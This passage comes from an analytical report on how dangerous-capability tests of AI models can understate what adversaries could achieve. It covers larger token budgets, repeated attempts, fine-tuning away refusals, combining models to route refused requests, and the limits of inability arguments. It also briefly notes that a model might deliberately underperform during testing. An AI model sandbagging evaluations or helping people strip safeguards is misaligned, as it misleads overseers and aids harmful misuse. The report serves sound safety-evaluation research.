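This problem affects Google's evidence less. Its September report draws partly on investigations by Mandiant, its incident-response business, as CyberInsider notes. Mandiant starts from an attack on an organisation, so it can uncover misuse of any company's model. It also finds familiar kinds of break-in, which gives some independent support to the view that most misuse is predictable. But organisations call in Mandiant when they think someone has broken into their computers, and a person under surveillance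 in Mali would probably never know there was anything to investigate.

Developers' lists of harms seem fairly reliable, much more so than their assumptions about who can cause those harms. This conclusion applies mainly to older or weaker models. Anthropic's report includes only one case of misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models, which was distillation, so there is almost no evidence of what people would do with the skills that first appeared in those models.

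## How much more can an adversary get out of a model than its testers did?

Other people may get more out of a model than its testers did, and researchers call the difference the elicitation gap. Nobody can measure it before release, because the people who might do better haven't tried yet. Researchers instead estimate it by testing a model in the usual way and then again with much more effort.

Adversaries can achieve more with a model by using the same methods that testers use to raise a score, such as better scaffolds, more attempts and further training. They can also let the model work longer on each attempt, combine it with other models, or use methods invented after the testers finished. Getting past safeguards, by contrast, only gives access to abilities the model already has.

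A test that doesn't separate refusal from inability can be badly misleading. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model with open weights, after its researchers had tried to make a copy as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ordinary version scored 0 on long written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. A copy trained to stop refusing and to do better at biology beat the experts' score of roughly 20%. The researchers attribute most of the gains in biology to the end of refusals and to a web browser. The original never refused on the cyber tests, so removing refusals could not raise its score there. Testers can avoid mistaking refusal for inability by using a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer everything.

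### More computing for each attempt

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model may use on a task, much as an exam has a time limit. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.

Raising the token limit used to make little difference. In early 2024, agents built on GPT-4 had stopped improving by the time they had used 500,000 tokens on a task. Outside testers also tried better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose the best of eight actions at each step. Together these raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, which could have been chance. OpenAI's training had earlier raised it from 5% to 30%. These results suggested that outsiders could not easily get much more out of a model that its developer had trained well to act as an agent.

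That is no longer true of attacks on software. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular in March 2026, reports that models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate. The average run at the higher limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60.

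The pattern was similar on AISI's 32-step network attack. According to *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59% and required no technical skill from the operator. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps at the lower budget, compared with the 16 AISI reported at the higher one. No model took over the whole network on fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded no complete attacks, even by Claude Mythos Preview.

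The token budget also affects AISI's estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task for that estimate, to keep results comparable over time. With that budget, the best models in AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they succeeded as often on tasks that take about 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is less certain because it exceeds the longest task in the suite, which was 12 hours when AISI described it in May. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. A test with a small token budget can understate both how capable models are and how quickly they are improving.

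Part of the reason is that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly in line with the time a person would need. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and serious attacks are usually long.

Larger token budgets don't help everywhere. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity.

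| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
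| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks gained little because testers already use large budgets for them. HealthBench is more interesting, since a budget about 600 times the usual one made almost no difference. (The mathematics figure is very uncertain, as it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.)

AISI suggests that extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program. A model answering a medical question cannot check its answer this way. OpenAI's worst-case tests fit this explanation, since taking the most common answer from many copies of a model did not improve scores on two sets of biology questions. On present evidence, an adversary with plenty of computing power gains much more in cybersecurity than in biology.

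### More attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task with probability p on each attempt. The chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds at a task in 1 of every 1,000 attempts on average, a tester who makes 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5% chance of seeing any success, and would probably report that the model never succeeded. An adversary who makes 5,000 attempts with the same model, tools and prompts has a 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once.

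The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the attempts are independent. If a model succeeds on 1 in 1,000 attempts, averaged over 1,000 targets, it might have a 1 in 1,000 chance against each target. At least one of 5,000 attempts on any given target would then probably succeed. Or the model might always succeed against one target and never against the others, so an adversary who picked a target at random would have a 0.1% chance of success, however many attempts they made. Most sets of tasks are somewhere in between. The model solves the easier tasks early, and further attempts add fewer and fewer successes.

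Attempts can also affect one another. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between targets that an attacker can reset, such as a private copy of a program, and targets that keep track of failed attempts, such as a login page that locks the account after a few wrong guesses. Against the second kind, the attacker may get only one real attempt, so Wei and colleagues set k to 1. But an attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts, because p rises from one attempt to the next.

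OpenAI's researchers estimated that the copy of gpt-oss they had trained for cyber work would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of a set of professional "capture the flag" puzzles. They thought a well-resourced group searching open-source code might make that many attempts, but that needing so many would probably deter an intruder trying to stay hidden on a live system.

More attempts also help only if someone can recognise the successful one. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and gave credit if any answer was right. This added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam when the models were told whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when they were not. Even the lower figure overstates performance in ordinary use, where the user would have to know which answer to keep. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse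 one.

An adversary has a cost advantage over testers because it can concentrate on one target. At $10 a run, 5,000 attempts at one task would cost $50,000. McFadyen and colleagues' data include 71 cyber puzzles with five runs each, which would cost about $3,550 at that price. Running every puzzle 5,000 times would cost about $3.55 million. Testers with a long list of tasks can seldom afford enough runs to find rare successes on each one.

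### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict rare failures without making all those attempts. Their misuse experiments tested whether a model would reveal information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. These experiments mostly concern safeguards, or how reliably a model withholds what it knows, but the statistical problem is the same.

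The method starts by giving each request its own probability of drawing out the harmful answer. Most requests that seem to fail still have some tiny chance of working. If n requests have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that at least one of them works is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the earlier formula without the assumption that every attempt has the same chance. Much of the total risk often comes from a few requests with unusually high probabilities, so the researchers need to predict the highest probability among many more requests than they have tested.

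The forecasting method uses a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events such as record floods. It converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to how rare they are. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of requests.

In practice, each tenfold increase in requests should shrink the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the best of 100 requests works once in 10⁸ tries and the best of 1,000 works once in 10⁴. The exponent has halved, so the method predicts that the best of 10,000 will work once in 10², and the best of 100,000 about once in 10. Testers could therefore predict from 1,000 requests that almost never work that a set of 100,000 would include one that works fairly often.

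When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their combinations of test size and deployment size, the share was 72%. That is impressive for such a small sample, but a factor of ten matters. If the forecast is 1 in 1,000 and the truth is 1 in 10,000, then 5,000 attempts have a 39% chance of success, not the 99.3% that the forecast implies. Some errors were much larger, since the average was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten). The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

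The main experiments measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate directly from the model. A smaller experiment, which counted any answer containing a key piece of information, also gave fairly accurate forecasts. But every experiment drew both the test requests and the later requests from the same source. An adversary who studies the model's replies and changes approach is no longer drawing requests from that source, and none of the experiments included one. The method is therefore better suited to forecasting what many ordinary attempts will produce than what a determined expert will obtain.

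### Better tools and further training

Wei and colleagues studied what an adversary could do with a small budget and no outside help. They tried five ways to improve an open model with 32 billion parameters: more attempts, more steps per attempt, prompts that the model rewrote after failures, training on the model's own successful solutions, and a better workflow in the scaffold. With eight hours on one high-end chip, they raised its score on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40% relative to its starting score. The test had only 36 puzzles, from a competition for high-school students, so the exact figure means little. But the result does show that a model can improve noticeably without expert advice if a program can check whether it has succeeded.

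In its test of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed a much stronger adversary who had technical expertise, good equipment for reinforcement learning and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. For biology, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. The trained model did slightly better than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's biology tests and worse on the others. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

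The cyber training achieved very little. Training on 264 puzzles raised the score on harder puzzles by so little that the gain could have been chance. Copying solutions from a stronger model and choosing the best of several next steps added no more than four points. On simulated networks, the model completed nothing without hints. Most of its failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon, which have little to do with security. OpenAI had already trained it extensively to act as an agent, so a little more training on cyber puzzles could not easily fix those faults.

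OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that, even after this training, the model did not reach OpenAI's "High" danger threshold in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion because it wanted to release the model, but few developers have published such a demanding test of their own product. The researchers admit that their training data was limited, that their scaffolds were simple, and that they did not try restoring the hazardous texts they had removed from the original training data. They also warn that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level even if each model is only slightly more capable than the last.

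The test is now over a year old, and its cyber result may not apply to newer models. An agent that gives up too soon gains little from specialist training or a larger budget, but a model that can already keep working for hours might gain much more.

### Other models and later methods

An adversary can combine several models. *The Capability Frontier* compares 21 models on 16 benchmarks and finds that using the best model for each question, at the same cost as the best single model, cuts errors by 54%. Allowing repeated runs as well raises the reduction to 82%. Both figures assume a selector that always picks the right answer, so they are upper limits on what combining models could achieve.

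Models can also build on each other's work. In tests described in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the US research organisation RAND, one model used the progress another had already made in breaking into a system, which saved time and money. A tester who examines each model alone would miss this. Combining models can also get around safeguards. For example, the virology platform in Anthropic's misuse report sent refused requests to a more permissive model.

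Methods invented after release are the hardest for testers to allow for. AISI's large budgets depend partly on compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long session with a summary so that the model can keep working. Adding such a technique to an existing scaffold may get more out of a model without changing its weights. Falling prices have a similar effect, since a budget that only a state can afford today may be cheap in a few years.

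### Removing knowledge before release

Developers can try to limit the gap by keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject and were no worse at unrelated tasks. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of threat-related text, over ten times as much as safeguards added after training withstood.

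This is good evidence that some knowledge is hard to restore, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, far less computing than the millions of dollars OpenAI allowed its imagined adversary would buy. The tests also measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to cause harm. And when O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. An additional safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both trained the model further and supplied it with passages. The researchers point out that a person who can find the passage may not need the model much.

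Filtering out individual tokens may work better than filtering out whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) compared the two in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as models grew, which is encouraging, though leading models are vastly larger than any in the experiment.

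How long the effect lasts depends heavily on how one measures it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also used medicine, and counted the training needed before a filtered model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one. A model with about 1 billion parameters needed 0.1 million tokens, perhaps a dozen articles. When the model had also been trained to be bad at medical text, at intervals throughout its original training, it needed 2.09 million tokens, about twenty times as many but still only a few hundred articles. These figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because a model can learn to predict the style of medical writing before it has learned many facts. Even after much more training, the specially trained model in *DETER* did worse on medical questions than the one with filtering alone.

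Partial filtering may do very little. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of biology in some of gpt-oss's training data, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as a similar model trained without that reduction. Filtering also seems better at removing facts than skills. If the ability to attack software comes largely from learning ordinary programming, as the evidence on transfer suggests, a developer could remove every text about hacking and still leave most of that ability.

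### When testers have the advantage

Before release, a developer's testers have several advantages over most adversaries. They can use a version of the model without refusals, train it with the company's equipment and ask experts for help. In their tests, the model often gets confirmation when it succeeds, which a real target may not provide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove an open model's safeguards. A careful expert test probably overstates what these people could achieve.

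But low skill is becoming less of an obstacle. RAND notes that some people still find installing and running an AI agent daunting, but that this barrier is falling quickly, partly because chatbots can explain how to do it. With open weights, only one person needs the skill to remove a safeguard. Wallace and colleagues point out that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, which anyone can download.

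Adversaries have the greatest advantage when they can work on a private copy of the target and use a program to check the results. Searching for flaws in published software meets both conditions. The advantage is much smaller when each failure uses up scarce materials or alerts a defender, because adversaries then can't make thousands of attempts, even if computing is cheap.

An adversary can also get more out of a model whose weights are public. When a company keeps the weights private, an adversary usually can't retrain the model freely and has to make thousands of attempts on a service the company can monitor. If someone discovers a new method, the company can close accounts, strengthen safeguards or withdraw the model. With open weights, the adversary can retrain the model, run it unobserved and apply later methods to the same copy. Testers of an open model therefore need to allow more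 for future improvements, and have less evidence about how much to allow.

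## What does a passed test prove?

A model passes a test for a dangerous capability by failing at the task. A pass proves that one group of testers, using particular methods, could not get the model to do particular tasks. Developers usually want to show that nobody will be able to do serious harm with the model, which is a much broader claim.

The case against drawing that broader conclusion has four steps:

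1. A general-purpose model may have skills that nobody has tested.
2. People who misuse it choose the goal and the method, and may choose ones the testers did not.
3. A success shows that the model has an ability, but a failure shows only that these testers, with these methods, did not find it.
4. So a model can fail at every dangerous task on a developer's list and still help someone do serious harm.

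A model can clearly have skills that assessors didn't test, and people can misuse it in ways assessors didn't expect. But scores on different tasks tend to rise together, so assessors can often make a decent guess about an untested skill. These possibilities also don't show how likely serious harm is. Most of the disagreement is about what a failure shows.

### Lower and upper bounds

Someone who lifts 100 kilograms can lift at least that much, so the success sets a lower bound on their strength. Failing to lift 150 doesn't set an upper bound, because they might manage it after a rest or with better technique.

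The same is true of models. Let a model's capability at a task be the best success rate that anyone could get from it, using any method. Testers try only some of the possible methods, so

best rate the testers found ≤ best rate anyone could find

To show that a model is dangerous, an assessor needs the right-hand side to be above some threshold, and a high enough test score establishes that. To show that it is safe, the assessor needs the right-hand side to be below the threshold. A low test score doesn't establish that, because the right-hand side could be much larger than the left. (Leaked answers and shortcuts can make a success misleading too, but testers can check for them by changing the task.)

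A model's test score can fall far below what the model is able to do, so it isn't a reliable upper bound. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. On a published benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it had several.

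Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. They consider the lack of an upper bound on a model's abilities a fundamental limit of testing that more thorough tests of the current kind cannot remove. They also say that a failure is not, on its own, strong evidence that an ability is missing. That seems too sweeping. It holds when a model narrowly fails, or fails after little effort by the testers. But if experts work on a model for months and it cannot do even the first step, that is substantial evidence that the ability is missing.

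Many people hold the milder view that tests can't yet rule out a capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes current tests as "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability".

### What 100 failures in a row show

Statistics does offer an upper bound of a kind. Suppose testers have a collection of 10,000 programs, all with the same type of flaw. They pick 100 at random, and the model fails to break into any of them. If p is the share of the whole collection that the model could break into under the same conditions, the chance of 100 failures in a row is about

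(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

If p, the share of programs the model can break into, were 3%, the chance that it would fail on all 100 tested programs would be 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.8%. A higher p would make that result even less likely, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3%.

For n failures in a row, the bound is the value of p that makes (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and

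p ≈ 3/n

This is the "rule of three". A thousand failures in a row would give a bound of 0.3%.

Even within the collection, the bound may not be very reassuring, since 3% of 10,000 programs is 300. The bound also covers only the testers' methods. An attacker with a better scaffold or a larger budget for repeated attempts would have a different p.

The bound applies only to the kind of task tested. If all the programs had memory errors, the result gives no direct evidence about flaws in login systems. MIRI (2024) made this point to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, adding that attackers might help the model by giving it suitable documentation. Suppose a tenth of the tasks people attempt are of an untested kind. The model's overall success rate could then be as high as 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 100% = 12.7%. An assessor could lower that figure by showing that the two skills usually rise together, but would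 need evidence other than the 100 failures.

The bound also doesn't apply to tasks that someone chose because the model does well on them, since it only limits the model's average success rate. Suppose the model can break into exactly 100 of the 10,000 programs. A random sample of 100 would include none of them about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). An attacker who knows which programs they are will succeed every time, and one who doesn't know can try all 10,000 and keep the successes.

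Transfer and deliberate choice are worse together. Suppose there are ten kinds of attack and the testers have thought of nine. The model fails at all nine but succeeds half the time at the tenth, because training in ordinary programming happened to improve that skill. If people spread their attempts evenly across all ten, 5% of attempts succeed. Once attackers discover the tenth kind, they will try only that, and half their attempts will succeed. Without the untested skill, attackers would have no successful attack to concentrate on. Like the testers, they don't know beforehand where the model is strong, but there may be many of them, and they can share what they find.

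### What a developer has to assume

Developers can still use a model's failure at tasks to argue that it is safe. In an inability argument, they claim that the model cannot do the harmful thing, however people use it. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, compare this to arguing that a diamond is safe because the would-be robber is an infant. If the argument holds, nobody needs to know whether the safeguards work. According to Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, developers in late 2024 relied primarily on inability arguments to claim that their systems couldn't cause a catastrophe.

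A companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), identifies three assumptions that such an argument needs when the model already exists.

For a passed test to prove that a model is safe, the developer must have considered every relevant way of causing harm. Developers' lists of harms have held up fairly well so far, but their expectations about how those harms could be caused and who could cause them have not.

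The proxy tasks must be valid, meaning that a model that fails the proxy cannot do the dangerous task. This is a stricter requirement than a correlation between performance on the two tasks. If an attacker could skip the tested step, or have a person or another model do it, failing the proxy proves very little.

For a passed test to be good evidence, the testers must also have drawn out enough of the model's ability. For misuse, they need to draw out as much as the people who might misuse the model could, not everything it could ever do. If the model deliberately underperformed during testing, its failures would be even weaker evidence that it lacks the ability.

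Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions needed to predict what future models will be unable to do, including that warning signs will appear early enough for testers to catch them. They want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions, justify them and submit them to outside experts. Publication seems well worth requiring, because companies sometimes leave out their reasoning. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* discusses OpenAI's o3, which matched or beat human experts on three biology tests and did well on a fourth. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but didn't explain how it had inferred this from the scores.

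Barnett and Thiergart would also halt development when a developer can't justify its assumptions. This requirement is far more demanding because they think many of the assumptions can't currently be justified well.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) shows what a fully stated inability argument might look like for cyberattacks. It divides the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into smaller claims, until each is specific enough to test. One such claim is that the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer then has to show that its puzzles are good proxies for such attacks and that its testers tried hard enough. The template also lists "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false. For example, testers under commercial pressure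 could be tempted to choose tasks that the model does badly.

New kinds of attack don't fit this scheme, because nobody can test for them beforehand. For those, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline quickly. They acknowledge that harm could happen before the developer can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Even a careful inability argument depends partly on how well the developer can respond if the argument turns out to be wrong.

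### Testers who stand in for attackers

An assessor who only cares about misuse doesn't need to know the most a model could ever do. It is enough to know the most that real attackers could get it to do. Some safety researchers therefore use testers as "bounding adversaries", meaning people at least as good at drawing out dangerous behaviour as any attacker they stand in for. If they really are that good, then

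best rate attackers find ≤ best rate testers find

If the testers are at least as capable as the attackers, and the testers' best success rate is below the dangerous level, the attackers' best rate must be below it too. This supplies the missing upper bound, but it relies on a new assumption about people. An assessor can examine that assumption more easily than a model's hidden abilities, by comparing the two sides' skills, staff, equipment and time. Barnett and Thiergart accept that the method could work in principle, but think current evaluations fall well short of it.

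A passed test is most informative about amateurs using a model whose weights are private, because the developer's testers then have better access and usually more expertise. Testers have more trouble matching states, partly because states keep their abilities secret. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that sophisticated attackers may not bother to draw skills out of a model that is worse than their own experts. They would have more reason to try if the model exceeded human ability or let them automate attacks on a large scale.

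The bound also holds only while neither the model nor the methods available to attackers change. With private weights, a developer can repeat its tests when those methods improve. Once the weights are public, the testers would have to match the efforts of everyone who will ever work on the model, which no group could do. If private weights were stolen, the same problem would arise, and the testers would no longer have more access to the model than attackers do.

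Large numbers of attackers can also beat testers who are better than any one of them. Suppose the testers have a 50% chance of finding a certain trick, while each of 10,000 attackers has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If the attackers work independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. Attackers often copy one another, so the real figure would be lower, but comparing the testers with the best single attacker would still be a mistake.

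Testers must also be able to recognise a success. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that an evaluation can certify only distinctions that the evaluator is able to make. This matters little when success is easy to check, such as whether a program broke into a computer, but it matters more when experts have to judge whether an unfamiliar scientific plan would work. It will matter still more if models become better scientists than the people grading them.

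### Is this too much to ask?

Nobody demands absolute proof of safety from any other technology. Goemans and colleagues say explicitly that a safety case is an argument that risk is acceptable, not a guarantee of safety. Aviation authorities, for instance, rate a hazard by both its severity and its likelihood, and tolerate a severe one only if it is sufficiently improbable.

The comparison with cars doesn't show that testing AI models is enough, though. Clymer and colleagues point out that ordinary test statistics aren't enough for cars either, because far more cars are on the road than anyone tests thoroughly. Manufacturers also test individual parts and build in redundancy, so that one broken part needn't cause a crash. AI developers understand the inner workings of their models much less well. Unlike a brake cable, a model also faces attackers who search for the conditions in which it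 will fail. The analogy justifies accepting some risk, but we can't use it to estimate how much risk is left after a model fails its tests.

A better reply is that a probability would be enough. MIRI itself proposed such thresholds, such as refusing any deployment with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing over 1,000 deaths, but added that there were no good methods for telling whether a model had crossed one. Goemans and colleagues stated their threshold in words because numbers would imply a precision they did not have.

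By the rule of three, bounding the success rate at 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 failures in a row. Running 3,000 tasks is manageable, but they would have to be a random sample of future misuse, which nobody can draw.

An assessor could instead put probabilities on the assumptions. Suppose each of Barnett and Thiergart's three assumptions is 90% likely to hold, independently of the others. The chance that all three hold is 0.9³ ≈ 73%, so the chance that at least one is false is about 27%. Suppose also that when at least one is false, the model is dangerous only one time in twenty. The chance of having wrongly cleared a dangerous model is then about 0.27 × 0.05 ≈ 1.4%. That might be acceptable for a harm on the scale of ordinary fraud, but it is about 14 times too high for a harm with a limit of 1 in 1,000.

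Those inputs are invented, and real ones would mostly be expert guesses. The exercise is still useful because it shows which guess matters most. Goemans and colleagues recommend work on assigning such probabilities. So probabilistic bounds could be enough in principle, and rough ones may already be enough for moderate harms. But for catastrophic harms, the uncertainty about the inputs is larger than the risk to be ruled out.

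### Failing at much easier tasks

The best defence of inability arguments is that a model may fail at tasks far easier than the dangerous one. If it can't write a simple working program, it almost certainly can't carry out a long cyberattack on its own. Researchers call these easier abilities precursors. When a model lacks them, the developer only has to show that its testers didn't underestimate the model by enough to close the gap between the easy task and the dangerous one, rather than that they found everything the model can do.

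Clymer and colleagues call this distance a margin of safety, and use OpenAI's early model GPT-2 as an example. Nobody can completely rule out a future scaffold that would make GPT-2 dangerous, but the model is so weak that a catastrophe is very unlikely. Goemans and colleagues reason similarly when they recommend testing the least demanding ways of causing harm first. If a model can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones, including some that nobody has listed. Testing the easier tasks therefore does more to address the worry about unknown misuses than adding hard tasks to the list would, though it addresses that worry only partly.

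The argument works only if the precursor is necessary for the dangerous ability. People can misjudge which ability comes first, because some tasks that are easy for people are hard for models, and vice versa. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability also has to be large compared with the jump from one model to the next. Barnett and Thiergart warn that the two could appear together, for instance if the same improvement in training produced both.

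A model that is weaker on most tests isn't necessarily weaker on the one that matters. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, was below its higher danger thresholds, largely on the grounds that stronger Claude models were also below them. But Haiku 5.5 did better than Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on one part of one test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences. It struggled to use those predictions to design anything, so Anthropic's overall conclusion is probably right.

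### When models succeed at the easier tasks

In March 2024 Clymer and colleagues rated dangerous-capability tests as strong evidence for then-current models, but expected them to become weaker evidence as models improved, because a model useful enough to automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. Leading models have since moved much closer to having such abilities. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning in Stanford's AI Index that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

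Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with different safeguards, shows the change in biology. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 Anthropic considers notable. On a virology test with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. It did badly on a third kind of test, designing DNA fragments, but Anthropic plans to retire that test because it doubts that the scores indicate whether a design would work.

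These successes remove the easiest argument that the model is safe, but they don't prove that it is dangerous, since the laboratory trial with novices showed how far written answers about biology can be from practical help. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and says that the science of evaluation can't yet give "dispositive answers". It faced the same problem in 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* recounts that Anthropic added protections because it could not clearly rule the danger out.

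Anthropic now treats Mythos 5.1 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It says the model falls short only of a higher threshold, for new weapons, and holds that judgement "with some uncertainty". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has also reworded this higher threshold. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" with novel weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic accepts in its August risk report that its models may give relevant actors significant uplift, which might have been enough to meet the threshold under the old wording, though the new wording may well describe the danger better.

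The evidence for the remaining claim comes largely from evaluations involving people. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, and none rated it equal to a world-leading specialist. They found that it had few new ideas and made mistakes that took expertise to catch. In a less reassuring exercise, five small teams used the model to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the teams with plant specialists from those without, and the best non-specialist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agrees that the non-specialists largely overcame their lack of expertise. Five teams planning a defence on paper can't show that a model could replace a weapons expert, but one would expect this kind of result if it were getting closer. An independent assessment by MCNAIR also notes that the finding depends heavily on human-intensive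 evaluations, which are hard to repeat for every new model.

The same thing has happened with tests of whether a model could automate research. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report judged the catastrophic risk from this to be very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the relevant tests. METR (2026) would probably have rejected the conclusion if that had been the only evidence, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

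That was a reasonable way to settle the question, but it came after release. It also works much better for research than for misuse, because a company that automated a field of science would probably tell people, while someone who used a model to plan an attack would try to hide it.

Inability arguments are still convincing for weak models and for tasks far beyond what a leading model can do. They are much less convincing for the abilities that developers now worry about most. Buck Shlegeris, an evaluations researcher quoted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, predicted that these arguments would fail within a year. A developer who can no longer rely on them has to show that the model's safeguards prevent people from doing serious harm with it.

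## How can assessment depend less on known tasks?

Assessors can rely less on a fixed list of tasks by predicting performance on tasks they haven't run, giving credit for any route to a harmful result, watching how people use a model after release, or measuring something more general than tasks. Some of these methods help find untested skills, and others help with unforeseen misuses.

### Predicting performance from what a task demands

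ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels) is a method for predicting how a model will do on a task it has never attempted. The ADeLe Team published it in *Nature* in 2026. They describe each task by its demands on 18 scales, including reasoning, attention, comprehension and knowledge of several sciences. A rubric based on expert advice defines the levels of each scale.

An assessor first rates the demands of existing benchmark questions on all 18 scales, then runs the model on them. The results show how the model's success rate falls as each demand rises, which gives a profile of its abilities. To predict performance on a new task, the assessor rates the task on the same scales and compares its demands with the profile. For example, a model that usually copes with level 4 on chemistry knowledge but only level 2 on attention would probably fail a task that needs level 3 on both, even though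 its chemistry scores look excellent.

The team tested the method on 15 models and scored it using AUROC, the chance that the method gave a question the model got right a higher probability of success than one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The method averaged about 0.82 on new questions from familiar tasks and about 0.80 on tasks it had not seen, where scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.85 across models. This small drop on unfamiliar tasks is the kind of evidence an assessor needs.

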